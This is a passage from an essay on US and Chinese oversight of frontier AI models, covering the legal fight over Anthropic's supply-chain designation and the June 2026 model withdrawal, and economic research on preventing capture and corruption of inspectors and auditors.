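In a four-page memo giving the department's reasons, Emil Michael, an under secretary, wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. The operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to press reports cited in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Amodei had already told the department that Anthropic had no objection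 to that use.

An army has good security reasons to avoid depending on a supplier that decides which missions its product may be used for, especially when only the supplier can retrain the product.

### Two courts, two answers

The department relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. The older law, section 3252, lets the secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive systems if "an adversary" might sabotage or maliciously alter them. According to Lawfare, Congress passed it after a foreign intelligence service used malware on a USB drive to get into military networks. The newer law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, is broader and covers the risk that "any person" might "manipulate" a product to deny its function.

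On 27 August the California court struck down the designation under section 3252, along with most of the bans that Trump and Hegseth had announced. By then the department had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Nobody disputed that Anthropic cannot access a model once it is running on military systems. The department's remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, partly because the company had criticised the department in the press. The court called the penalty unlawful retaliation for speech. It also found that the department had denied Anthropic a chance to respond beforehand, and that Anthropic did not meet the law's definition of a supply-chain risk.

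The dates are the most damaging evidence. Michael's memo is dated 2 March, three days after Hegseth announced the result, and the department's records contain no earlier finding of a supply-chain risk from Anthropic. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract they were still negotiating and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority read "manipulate" to include changes made with good intentions, writing that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic had no kill switch, but it shaped Claude's behaviour each time it trained a new version, and the department would need new versions. The majority accepted that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech, but found that the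 department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term. The majority had "no quarrel" with the California court's reading of the narrower law.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the verbs around "manipulate", such as "sabotage", showed that Congress meant deliberate subversion, whereas Anthropic had enforced its restrictions openly. She warned that under the majority's reading, whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.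 Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to a rehearing.

The majority's argument about retraining applies to every developer, so it can't explain why the department chose Anthropic. Anthropic was different because it had refused the clause. Even on the majority's account, then, Hegseth used a power meant for insecure supplies to win a dispute over contract terms. Whether that is an abuse depends on how broadly Congress meant the power to apply, and Henderson has the better argument on this point.

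The breadth of the original ban is harder to defend. Security concerns could explain removing Claude from weapons systems, but not making a company that sells boots to the army stop using Claude to write advertisements. The California court pointed out that the department was always free to choose another supplier.

Other suppliers' contracts would be useful evidence. If the department has accepted similar limits from another developer, the label looks like punishment, whereas excluding every supplier that refused the clause would be harsh but consistent. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors had never raised such concerns, so there may be no close comparison yet.

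### Early access, but no licence

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Such a model can help defenders repair hospital or banking systems, but it can also help attackers break into them. Some officials began talking about an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press. Trump shelved a draft order in May because he worried that its 90-day review of new models would slow innovation. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had left his White House job in March, reportedly helped persuade him, and dropped his opposition once the review period was shortened to 30 days, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026).

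Trump signed the shorter version on 2 June. Under the text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Agencies then had 60 days to design a voluntary framework in which a developer would

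- ask the government whether a model is covered,
- give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and
- help the government choose those partners.

The order doesn't specify when the public gets the model or who can be a trusted partner, although people often describe the process as a 30-day review before public release.

The order also states that nothing "in this section" authorises a mandatory licence or permit for new models. This limits only what officials can do under the framework. A later section preserves every power that agencies already have under other laws, including the power to control exports.

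### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used that power to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Mythos 5 and from Fable 5, the version open to the public. To comply, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the department's letter gave no details of the security concern.

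The cause was reportedly a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Amazon, which has invested heavily in Anthropic and also builds its own models, had reported one to the administration. According to RANE (2026), the report made the White House worry about China's access. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and mostly amounted to asking the model to fix faults in a particular piece of code. It had revealed a few minor flaws that were already known, and Anthropic found that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could detect them too. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

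A cautious government might well have done this. If officials believe that a foreign power can use a model to attack hospitals, it makes sense to stop access first and check the details afterwards. The government also ended the controls after 18 days, which suggests it had a particular problem in mind. Even the Center for American Progress, a think tank that strongly opposes the administration, concedes in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the action may have been legitimate.

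The evidence for retaliation is that the letter targeted a company the administration was fighting in court and gave it nothing specific to answer. The Brennan Center reports that the administration's allies deny any connection with the Pentagon dispute. Reporting on the people involved gives their denial some support. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter, and that Amazon had taken its concerns to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whom one source called "the more reasonable actor" compared with Hegseth. White House officials had also held friendly talks with Anthropic about Mythos in April.

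On the public evidence, alarm explains the withdrawal better than revenge does, though officials who distrusted Anthropic may have been more easily alarmed. If Commerce tried the same technique on GPT-5.5, got the same results and left that model alone, it would have to explain why it treated that model differently. Lifting the controls because of a fix to the safeguards would support the security explanation, while lifting them in return for an unrelated concession would count heavily against it.

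Whatever its motive, the government used a poor method when it restricted a product used by hundreds of millions of people without publishing a standard that the product had failed. Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, told Axios that the government had acted "arbitrarily and abruptly". Anthropic itself thinks the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

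### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished rules

Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, treats OpenAI's next model as a test of whether the government was singling out Anthropic. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI wrote that it was doing so at the government's request, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, reports that by October the Commerce Department had also reviewed a Google model.

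This makes it less likely that the June order was only about Anthropic. Still, OpenAI got a request before its launch and waited 12 days, while Anthropic got a legal order to withdraw products already on sale. The timing of the launches may explain the difference.

The reviews could be a sensible precaution for any model that might find dangerous software flaws, but they also look increasingly like licensing. OpenAI could in theory have refused, but it had just seen what the government could do to a competitor. A statutory licence would come with published criteria and a right of appeal. A company facing an informal request may not know what it has to prove, and it has no formal refusal to challenge in court.

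The administration finished the framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress, and The Information reported in November that it was still refusing to do so. Some secrecy is reasonable, because developers who knew the test questions could train their models to pass, and a list of what the NSA considers dangerous might help attackers. But these reasons apply much less to the procedure. Without revealing the test questions, the government could disclose who makes the decision, how long it may take, how trusted partners are selected and how a company can object.

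Scott Kupor, who co-chairs the president's AI task force, defends flexibility on other grounds. He told Curi it would be a mistake to write rules that assume a "static set of knowledge". That is a good argument against fixing a technical threshold in law, but a deadline or a right of appeal will not go out of date as quickly.

The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical president who gives the latest model to his own party before an election and keeps it from the other. There is no evidence that anything similar has happened. A record of each review would let outsiders check for subtler favouritism by comparing how long models with similar test scores waited and seeing whether the companies' political relations with the White House predicted the delay.

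### A small testing centre

The US government's testers are in a weak position to resist pressure. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department, assesses the safety of new models. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. In April a new director lost the job within days. The next one resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has been filling in since. The centre has stopped publishing its reports on how safely models perform, and members of Congress began asking why in August.

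Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Critics fear that political staff will soften findings that embarrass the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could give the centre more influence and perhaps more money. This is plausible, because an independent testing body may achieve nothing if senior officials ignore it.

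The centre's next budget will partly show who is right. Comparing the testers' drafts with what the White House passes on or publishes would reveal more. If warnings disappear between the two without a technical reason, the new arrangement is suppressing them. Outsiders can't make that comparison because the centre has stopped publishing its reports, though it might have stopped because it lacks staff or because its recent findings are classified.

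Weak testing also makes erratic decisions more likely, because a government that can't check a claim quickly must either ignore it or overreact. The June directive came before the NSA's testing process could have been running, as the Brennan Center points out, so officials acted on a report from another company. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which shares responsibility for designing that process, has lost a third of its staff.

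### The "Chokepoint State"

Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* explains the June order as part of a wider way of governing. It draws on the work of the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who describe how some states control others' access to crucial points in economic and information networks. On this account, the Trump administration organises its power around such chokepoints, which lets it reward allies, punish enemies and set rules without passing laws.

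The order makes the release of a new model a point of control. The NSA designates the model by a secret process, and the government and the developer then choose who gets it early. Since the order sets no date for wider release, access could stay limited to that group indefinitely. Large developers accept this because it gives them official backing and helps keep smaller rivals out. A law firm soon advised companies to approach agencies early to improve their chances of becoming trusted partners. If the argument is right, capture and abuse of power can support each other, because officials gain leverage over the industry and the biggest companies gain protection from competition.

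The article appeared before 12 June, so it explains the companies' cooperation by self-interest, but they have since had reason to be afraid as well. Anthropic's experience seems to support the article's claim that chokepoints are useful for punishing enemies. It also makes the article's expectation that the leading developers would benefit look less likely, since Anthropic is one of them and was the first to suffer.

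It also barely addresses whether the danger is real. If a model can find flaws in software that thousands of banks and utilities use, giving them a few weeks to fix those flaws before everyone else gets the model is a good reason for early access. And it treats the White House as having one plan, though Curi describes a divided administration in which Bessent and the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, favoured some oversight while Sacks and Michael were wary of it. Some of what looks like strategy may result from officials competing for control.

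The list of trusted partners would be a fair test of the theory. Elsewhere the order says operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities should get access to cybersecurity tools. A list full of organisations like these would support the security explanation, while one dominated by donors and political allies would support Just Security's.

### Approval in China

In China, political control is an open purpose of AI oversight. The Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require services to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit them from producing content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system. Before opening to the public, services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities, and in practice this registration works as a licence.

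For the assessment, a 2024 technical standard requires developers to prepare at least 500 questions that their model should refuse to answer, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those in a test. They must also prepare at least 500 that it should answer, including some about China's political system and history, and it may refuse no more than 5% of these. This discourages developers from making a model that avoids politics altogether. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that officials also question the models directly before approving them.

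Chinese officials who block a chatbot for criticising the Communist Party are using their power for a purpose set by law. That is not an abuse of power as defined here, though people who value free speech have good reason to object. Keeping officials within their legal purpose therefore protects the public only if that purpose is a good one. Chinese developers do at least know that officials will assess their models' political answers.

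The American order limits the NSA's test to hacking ability, so a demand about political content would be a clear sign of abuse. The Center for American Progress can easily imagine the administration making such demands in secret, partly because Trump has already issued an order against "woke AI". There is no public evidence that reviewers have made such demands, but while the framework stays unpublished, only the reviewers and the companies know what the reviewers ask for.

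## What keeps inspectors and regulators honest?

Somebody has to check the officials who review AI models in secret. Another official could do it, but she may be no more honest than they are, and the same is true of whoever checks her. The Roman poet Juvenal made this argument about husbands who set guards over their wives. His question, "Who will guard the guards themselves?", suggests that adding more supervisors never solves the problem.

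In his Nobel lecture in economics, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz (2007) argued that enforcement can succeed without an endless chain of guards. Lawmakers, he observed, design a game in which everyone chooses among legal moves, but people can also make illegal ones, such as selling an approval. Enforcement succeeds when the illegal moves are less attractive than the legal ones.

Some punishments need no guard, such as spikes that slash the tyres of drivers who leave a car park by the wrong exit. Some officials have principles that rule out corruption, and enough power or respect to discipline the people below them. Hurwicz called them "intervenors" and thought they existed but were rare. Even without them, voters can end the chain of guards watching guards by removing a supervisor who tolerates corrupt inspectors. Three guards could also watch one another in a circle, with the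 second watching the first, the third watching the second, and the first watching the third.

Ambition sometimes motivates officials to fight corruption as effectively as principle does. Hurwicz described an agency whose staff took bribes and gave a share to their supervisors, who passed a share further up. Senior judicial officials then set up a sting operation and had the corrupt staff arrested. These officials did not have to face voters, but the arrests advanced their careers and protected them from blame.

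These solutions, apart from the spikes, work only if someone learns of the corruption and has a reason to stop it. Voters could not punish the US tax service for its secret unit in 1969 because they didn't know it existed.

Another weakness of the circle of guards is that they can make deals with one another. In *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, Strulovici (2021) studied a chain in which each inspector investigates the one before. He assumed that nobody has scruples and that neighbours in the chain can always make a deal that benefits both. Suppose the first inspector faces a fine of $1 million for a false accusation. The second, who has caught her, needs a reward of at least $1 million for reporting it, or she could pay him more to keep quiet. But a reward that large tempts him to invent accusations. If the third inspector would expose an invented accusation half the time,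 the fine must be at least $2 million to deter him, and the third inspector then needs a reward of at least $2 million. The amounts double at each step, so the twelfth inspector's reward would have to exceed $1 billion.

Strulovici proved that honest monitoring is impossible in such a chain unless rewards or punishments can grow without limit. He concluded that institutions depend on ethical people. His assumptions are pessimistic, since most inspectors have some scruples, and two corrupt ones may not trust each other enough to make a deal. Much of the economic research on the problem is about how to make such deals more expensive or harder to arrange.

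### Pay and the chance of detection

A government can give an official a job that she would hate to lose. This is the idea behind Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*. Let V be the amount by which the job is worth more to her than her best alternative, b the size of a bribe, and p the chance that somebody detects it. If that happens, she loses both the job and the bribe. She stays honest if

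p × V ≥ (1 − p) × b

Suppose an inspector who takes a bribe has a 20% chance of being caught and losing both the bribe and the job, which is worth $2 million more than the alternative. The expected loss from losing the job is then $0.4 million. Bribes of up to $0.5 million fail, because the inspector has an 80% chance of keeping the money, and 80% of $0.5 million is also $0.4 million.

That might protect a building inspection, but releasing a frontier model earlier can be worth far more. A developer whose new model earns $10 million a day would gain $300 million by releasing it a month sooner, and could afford to offer the official $20 million. At the same chance of detection, she would refuse only if her job were worth $80 million more than the alternative. If it were still worth only $2 million more, the chance of detection would have to rise to 91%. With the original job and chance of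 detection, adding a prison sentence that she dreads as much as losing another $8 million would raise the largest bribe she would refuse to only $2.5 million. It may matter more that $20 million is hard to hand over secretly, a difficulty that Laffont and Tirole included in their own condition.

High pay also achieves little if nobody is looking for bribes. Di Tella and Schargrodsky found that higher wages reduced corruption in purchasing at Buenos Aires hospitals only when audits were reasonably likely (cited in Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*).

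An official is most tempted to abuse her position shortly before she leaves, when she has little left to lose by being dismissed. Becker and Stigler therefore proposed a pension that she would forfeit for misconduct. To avoid overpaying everyone, they would also charge new officials an entrance fee, which works like a bond. Few governments could recruit AI engineers on those terms. If a developer would pay an engineer several times her government salary, her government job may be worth no more to her than the alternative, or even less, and the threat of dismissal then won't deter her.

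Good pay makes regulators harder for companies to bribe, but it also gives power to whoever can dismiss them. If a minister wants a commissioner to delay a critic's model, she has more reason to obey when refusing would cost her $2 million. Good pay therefore protects against political pressure only if politicians can't dismiss regulators at will.

### Testing the inspector in secret

Becker and Stigler's condition is about an official who sells her decision, but an official might also skip the inspection. Rahman (2010), in *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?*, gives the example of Ann, a restaurant owner who hires Bob to compare the cash in the till with the night's bills. Only Bob knows whether he has counted the cash. A flat wage gives him no reason to count it, and if Ann pays him a bonus for each mismatch he reports, he can report one every night without counting.

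Rahman's solution is for Ann to take money from the till herself on some nights, without telling Bob, and to pay him only when his report matches what she did. Suppose she takes money one night in ten. She pays him $1,000 for correctly reporting a mismatch and $111 for correctly reporting none. If Bob reports no mismatch every night without looking, he earns $111 on nine nights out of ten, or about $100 a night on average. He would average the same by reporting a mismatch every night. If he counts the money, he is always right and averages about $200, so he will count unless he values his effort at more than $100. The reward for spotting the rare mismatch has to be larger because otherwise Bob could earn nearly as much by reporting no mismatch every night as he could by counting.

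Governments already test inspectors by planting threats for them to find. The US Transportation Security Administration has added images of bombs to baggage inspectors' screens, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government, has smuggled nuclear materials across the border to test patrols. For AI, a government laboratory could train a dangerous skill into an otherwise ordinary model and submit it for evaluation under a company's name. An evaluator who approved models without testing them would risk approving one the laboratory knew was dangerous.

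Such tests are better at catching laziness than bribery. Rahman acknowledges that his scheme fails if the people involved collude. In the AI example, someone at the laboratory could tell the evaluator which model was planted. Even without a leak, she could infer from a bribe offer that a submission was genuine, so she could catch every planted model and still sell approvals for real ones. To catch her, the government would have to send fake bribers as well. Police departments in Oakland and New York tried something close to this. Internal investigators dropped wallets containing marked money near patrol officers, and others set up fake gambling operations to see whether officers would offer protection in return for payment.

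Planted models also test evaluators only on dangers that someone already knows how to create, so an evaluator could find every one and still miss a new kind of risk.

Surprise is useful in ordinary audits too. A research brief from the Cato Institute (2022) reports that random audits work better than predictable ones when monitoring is costly and the people being audited can hide what they do. Some studies find that they work better even when monitoring costs nothing. A developer that knew when an inspection would happen and what it would cover could prepare for it.

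### Hiding the inspector's price

A company can bribe an inspector more cheaply if it knows how much she has to lose. Ortner and Chassang (2017), in *Making Corruption Harder*, worked out how much a government could save by keeping that amount secret. Suppose a factory gains $1 million by breaking a rule and would lose $2 million if the inspector reported it. If she hides the evidence, she has a 20% chance of losing her job. In this model she keeps the bribe even if she is fired, so she accepts any bribe larger than 20% of the job's value to her.

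If every inspector is paid the same, each job has to be worth $5 million. The factory must then pay a $1 million bribe, which is as much as it gained by breaking the rule.

Now suppose that half the inspectors, chosen at random, have jobs worth $5 million, while the other half have nothing to lose, and the factory can't tell them apart. A tiny bribe works only on those with nothing to lose. The rest report the factory, so its average loss is $1 million, which cancels its gain. A $1 million bribe works on all the inspectors but also cancels the gain. Breaking the rule doesn't pay in either case, and the government spends an average of $2.5 million per inspector instead of $5 million. By Ortner and Chassang's formula, the best spread of pay would reduce the average to about $1.5 million.

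They compare this to undercover policing. In Operation Ampscam, New York police officers posed as inspectors of electrical installations and arrested contractors who tried to bribe them. A contractor who could not tell a police officer from an inspector risked arrest whenever he offered a bribe.

Secret, random differences in pay can also backfire. Some inspectors would feel worse than others about taking a bribe, so a briber already has to guess how much to offer. Ortner and Chassang find that random pay differences help when weak scruples are more common than strong ones, and make things worse when strong scruples are more common. The government usually doesn't know which are more common among its inspectors.

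The number of reported violations is not enough to judge whether a new pay scheme for inspectors works. Reports might fall because companies are behaving better, or because more inspectors are hiding what they find. For the same reason, a fall in the number of frontier models that fail their safety tests would not prove that the models had become safer.

Hiding inspectors' pay from the companies they inspect would be difficult in AI oversight. The scheme depends on inspectors being unable to prove what they earn, but an evaluator who wanted a bribe could show the company her contract. It also works best when there are many inspectors and companies rarely meet the same one twice, but a handful of specialists may evaluate every frontier model.

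### Dividing the work

Splitting tasks among several regulators can also protect against capture. Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, showed that this can work even if all the regulators are self-interested. Each regulator has to lack some of the information the others have, which makes corrupt deals harder to reach.

For example, suppose one office tests whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and another tests whether hackers could steal the model. The first office finds a serious problem. Its silence is worth $50 million to the developer if the second office will approve the model, but nothing if the second office will block it. A corrupt official in the first office doesn't know which will happen, so she might demand $30 million when the developer has no reason to pay, and the deal fails. If one office did both tests,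 she would know what her silence was worth.

Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet (2010), in *The Public Management of Risk*, studied a different division, between officials who inspect a company before an accident and those who investigate afterwards. If the same officials do both, the company can spread its bribes over many occasions, and small bribes are easier to hide than large ones. If the jobs are separate, an inspector who takes a bribe risks someone else finding the evidence after an accident. Hiriart and colleagues found that separation makes capture harder and leads to more investigations.

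Canada's Department of Transport once set aviation safety rules, licensed airlines, ran airports and investigated crashes, so it might have had to blame itself for an accident. The government eventually gave the investigations to an independent board. The US Energy Department, by contrast, merged the office that wrote safety policy for its nuclear sites with the one that oversaw safety there. Hiriart and colleagues doubt that this was wise, though their argument rests on a model, not accident records.

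Dividing power over a company among several officials can also make corruption worse. Hiriart and colleagues cite work by the economists Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, who showed that each official may demand a bribe without regard to what the others take. The company then pays more in total than it would to one corrupt official.

A government can also have several people make the same decision. Suppose an unsafe model needs approval from three officials, each of whom has a 20% chance of being corruptible. If those chances are independent, the probability that all three are corruptible is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, compared with 4% for two officials.

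The low probability in that calculation depends almost entirely on the officials being independent. If one minister appoints all three and has a 20% chance of being corrupt, he can choose people who will do as he says, and the probability that all three fail may stay near 20%. A weaker link between the officials also raises the probability. Suppose there is a 10% chance of something that corrupts all three at once, such as jobs on offer from the same company, and otherwise each has an independent 11% chance of being corruptible. Each official still has a total risk of about 20%, but the probability that all three fail is just over 10%, more than twelve times the figure for independent officials.

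Extra approvals also stop more safe models. If each official wrongly blocks a sound application 10% of the time, the chance that all three approve it is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73%, so the system stops 27% of sound applications. Requiring only two approvals out of three is a compromise:

| Approvals needed | Unsafe model gets through | Sound model gets blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One official | 20% | 10% |
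| Two out of three | 10.4% | 2.8% |
| All three | 0.8% | 27.1% |

These figures assume that the officials are independent and that honest ones always recognise an unsafe model. If all three rely on the same flawed test, they will make the same mistake, even if they are honest.

Whether 27% is too high depends on how the harm from delay compares with the harm from an unsafe release. A developer could appeal against a mistaken refusal, but nobody can fully recall a model once people have copied it. A unanimous rule also gives each official a veto that she could use to extort money or punish a critic. Under the two-out-of-three rule, no official can block a model alone, but corrupting two officials is enough to get one approved. The same trade-off arises when several states must consent before anyone can use a shared key.

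### A public-interest group in the room

*Responsive Regulation*, by Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), starts from the dilemma that familiarity between inspectors and companies can help both cooperation and corruption. When an inspector deals with the same company for years, each side learns whether it can rely on the other, whether to fix problems without going to court or to keep a corrupt bargain. Agencies traditionally respond by rotating inspectors or narrowing their discretion, which makes corruption harder but also hinders useful cooperation.

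Ayres and Braithwaite propose an alternative they call tripartism, which brings in a public-interest group such as an environmental organisation or a trade union. The group would see all the information available to the regulator, take part in its negotiations with the company, and have the same right to go to court over a violation. In workplace safety, for example, an elected union representative could accompany the inspector, question her at the closing meeting, and start a prosecution if she wrongly declined to. Most Australian states had recently moved in this direction when Ayres and Braithwaite were writing.

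Under this arrangement, a company gains little by capturing only the regulator, because the group can still enforce the rule. Suppose winning over each body costs $2 million and lax enforcement is worth $9 million to the company. If only the regulator could enforce the rule, capturing it would leave the company $7 million better off. If four groups had the same powers, the company would have to spend $10 million to win over all five bodies, more than lax enforcement is worth. It would also waste its money if even one group refused. Ayres and Braithwaite suggest that a company would be foolish to offer a bribe to Ralph Nader, the American consumer campaigner.

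Companies can capture these groups too, so Ayres and Braithwaite want the groups to compete. Members who suspect their leaders have sold out can replace them or start a rival group. This is another answer to Juvenal, since nobody has to appoint a final guardian if outsiders can always challenge the current one.

The opposite problem is a group so zealous that it might sue a company that is already cooperating, because its members and donors enjoy a fight. Ayres and Braithwaite admit that they have less reason to expect restraint from such groups than from regulators. John Scholz studied 34 US states and found that workplace-safety enforcement was less effective where labour was more involved. Ayres and Braithwaite point out that poor enforcement may have caused the involvement, and that the workers in the study mostly filed complaints and had no real power.

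They call their case for tripartism "purely theoretical". *Self‐interest and responsive regulation*, a critique of their proposal, argues that they underestimate the subtle and varied ways interest groups exert influence. Weaker versions of tripartism exist in practice. Carpenter and Moss's book describes consumer panels that regulators must have by law, programmes that pay consumer groups' costs in regulatory proceedings, and independent government offices that represent the public when states set prices for electricity and other utilities.

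Giving the group full access to information would be the most difficult part for AI oversight. Test results might reveal how to get around a model's safeguards, and every extra person who saw them could leak them. A government could give security clearances to a few of the group's experts, but it would then be choosing its own watchdogs. It is also unclear who should represent the public, since one group may want to stop a model that another wants for medical research.

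### Auditors in Gujarat

Researchers have tested some of these mechanisms on real inspectors and officials. One of the best experiments took place in the Indian state of Gujarat, where heavily polluting factories must submit an annual environmental audit. The factories chose and paid their own auditors. On paper, the safeguards included a limit of three consecutive years with the same auditor and the loss of certification for false reports. But the price of an audit was often lower than the cost of taking the measurements, which suggests that some auditors never took them.

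Duflo and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to change the system for half of the 473 factories in their two-year study, selected at random. For these factories,

- the researchers assigned an auditor at random,
- a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee that covered the cost of proper measurements,
- engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the measurements, and
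- in the second year, the auditor's pay depended on how accurate the repeat measurements showed the reports to be.

The researchers also had engineers repeat measurements at some of the other factories, without using the results to reward or punish anyone. Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that pollution was below the legal limit. Many of the false figures were just below the limit, where they would look plausible. The new system reduced false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

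Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully under the new one. The improvement therefore didn't come simply from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. Factories in the new system also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest factories made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them.

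Duflo and colleagues introduced all the changes as one package, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Assigning auditors at random might have achieved little without the repeat measurements. They found some evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped in its own right, but that evidence did not come from the randomized part of the experiment.

### Roads in Indonesia and town halls in Brazil

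In *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), the economist Benjamin Olken tested government audits in more than 600 Indonesian villages that were building roads with public money. He told some villages, selected at random, that auditors would definitely check their project, when the usual chance was about 4%. After construction, engineers dug samples from the roads and estimated what the materials and labour should have cost. Olken compared these estimates with what the villages said they had spent.

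The share of spending that went missing was about 8 percentage points lower in the villages that expected an audit than in the other villages, where it was roughly 28%. Most of the losses therefore continued even when an audit was certain. Olken's explanation is that auditors often found procedural faults but not enough proof to punish anyone, so p in Becker and Stigler's condition remained well below one. In the audited villages, project leaders also gave more jobs to their relatives, which suggests that some switched to a form of favouritism that auditors were less likely to catch.

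Olken also tried inviting more villagers to the meetings where project leaders accounted for the money, but on average this had little effect on missing spending. Villagers did more to prevent the theft of wages, which cost some of them money directly, than the theft of materials, where each had reason to leave the effort to others. This gives some reason to doubt tripartism, although the villagers had far weaker powers than Ayres and Braithwaite would give a public-interest group.

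In 2003, Brazil's federal government began using a public lottery to select municipalities for audits of how they spent federal money. Eric Avis, Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan compared municipalities that had already been audited with others the lottery had selected for the first time. In *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (2018), they report that a past audit reduced later corruption by 8% and increased the chance of later legal action against corruption by 20%.

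They then used a model of politicians' choices to ask why corruption fell. Most of the reduction seemed to come from greater fear of punishment outside elections, such as prosecution, and less from fear of losing votes. Hurwicz's voters may therefore need prosecutors who can act between elections. This explanation depends more on the model's assumptions than the 8% figure does.

The percentages from the three studies measure different things, so they are not directly comparable. Still, it makes sense that the improvement in Gujarat was so large, since the new system stopped factories from choosing their auditors and also checked the auditors' work. In Indonesia, the audits became certain, but the auditors worked under the same rules as before. The Brazilian study measured how much of an audit's effect remained some time later.

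### How far these results apply to AI

Under the White House accord, AI companies hire their own auditors, which was also the main problem with the old system in Gujarat. The remedy could be similar, with auditors paid from a common fund and assigned to companies at random. Repeat tests should be easier for AI models than for factories in one respect, because a factory's pollution changes from day to day, while a second evaluator can test an exact copy of the same model.

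Repeat tests would be a less reliable check on auditors' honesty in AI than in Gujarat, which had legal limits on pollution and standard ways to measure it. There is no comparable standard for measuring whether a model could help someone make a weapon, and the answer may depend on how skilfully the evaluator questions it. Two honest evaluators could therefore disagree, and a government that paid them for matching each other might only encourage them to run the same easy tests.

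There are also far fewer frontier AI developers than there were factories in Gujarat. Auditors there could lose one factory's business and still find work at many others. An auditor who is strict with a frontier developer may worry about losing a large part of her future income, including any job she might want later. Random assignment does little to remove that worry if the same few auditors and companies keep meeting.

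The money at stake is larger too. Factories in Gujarat usually paid a few hundred dollars for an audit, so a fixed fee and a 20% chance of a repeat measurement could be enough to keep auditors honest. By Becker and Stigler's condition, the same chance of detection would be far too low to keep inspectors honest about a decision worth hundreds of millions of dollars to a developer. A government could afford to repeat every important test because there are few frontier models, but it would need more qualified staff than American and European testing bodies now have.

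The timing of a check also matters. Olken's engineers could measure a road after the village had built it, and an auditor in Brazil could examine last year's accounts. If an AI model could cause serious harm soon after release, a check a year later can't prevent that harm, though it can punish a dishonest evaluator and might deter the next one.

None of the three studies tested whether audits prevent capture by persuasion, in which an official sincerely adopts the industry's view. Repeating a measurement can expose a false pollution reading, but it can't show that an official has misjudged how much risk the public should accept.

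The studies in Brazil and Indonesia did not test audits of a national government. In Brazil, federal auditors examined local officials, and in Indonesia a government agency examined villages. If the White House uses AI reviews against its critics, no higher level of government can send auditors. Courts, Congress and voters would have to stop it, and they would first need some way to find out about it.

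## How can AI rules and institutions be made hard to undermine?

Officials need less watching when the rules leave them less to decide. A customs officer who must stop every crate heavier than 100 kilograms has little room to sell favors, because anyone with a scale can check her work. If she may stop any crate she considers unsafe, a smuggler can pay her to let his through, and a minister can ask her to stop one that belongs to a critic.

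### Fixed limits

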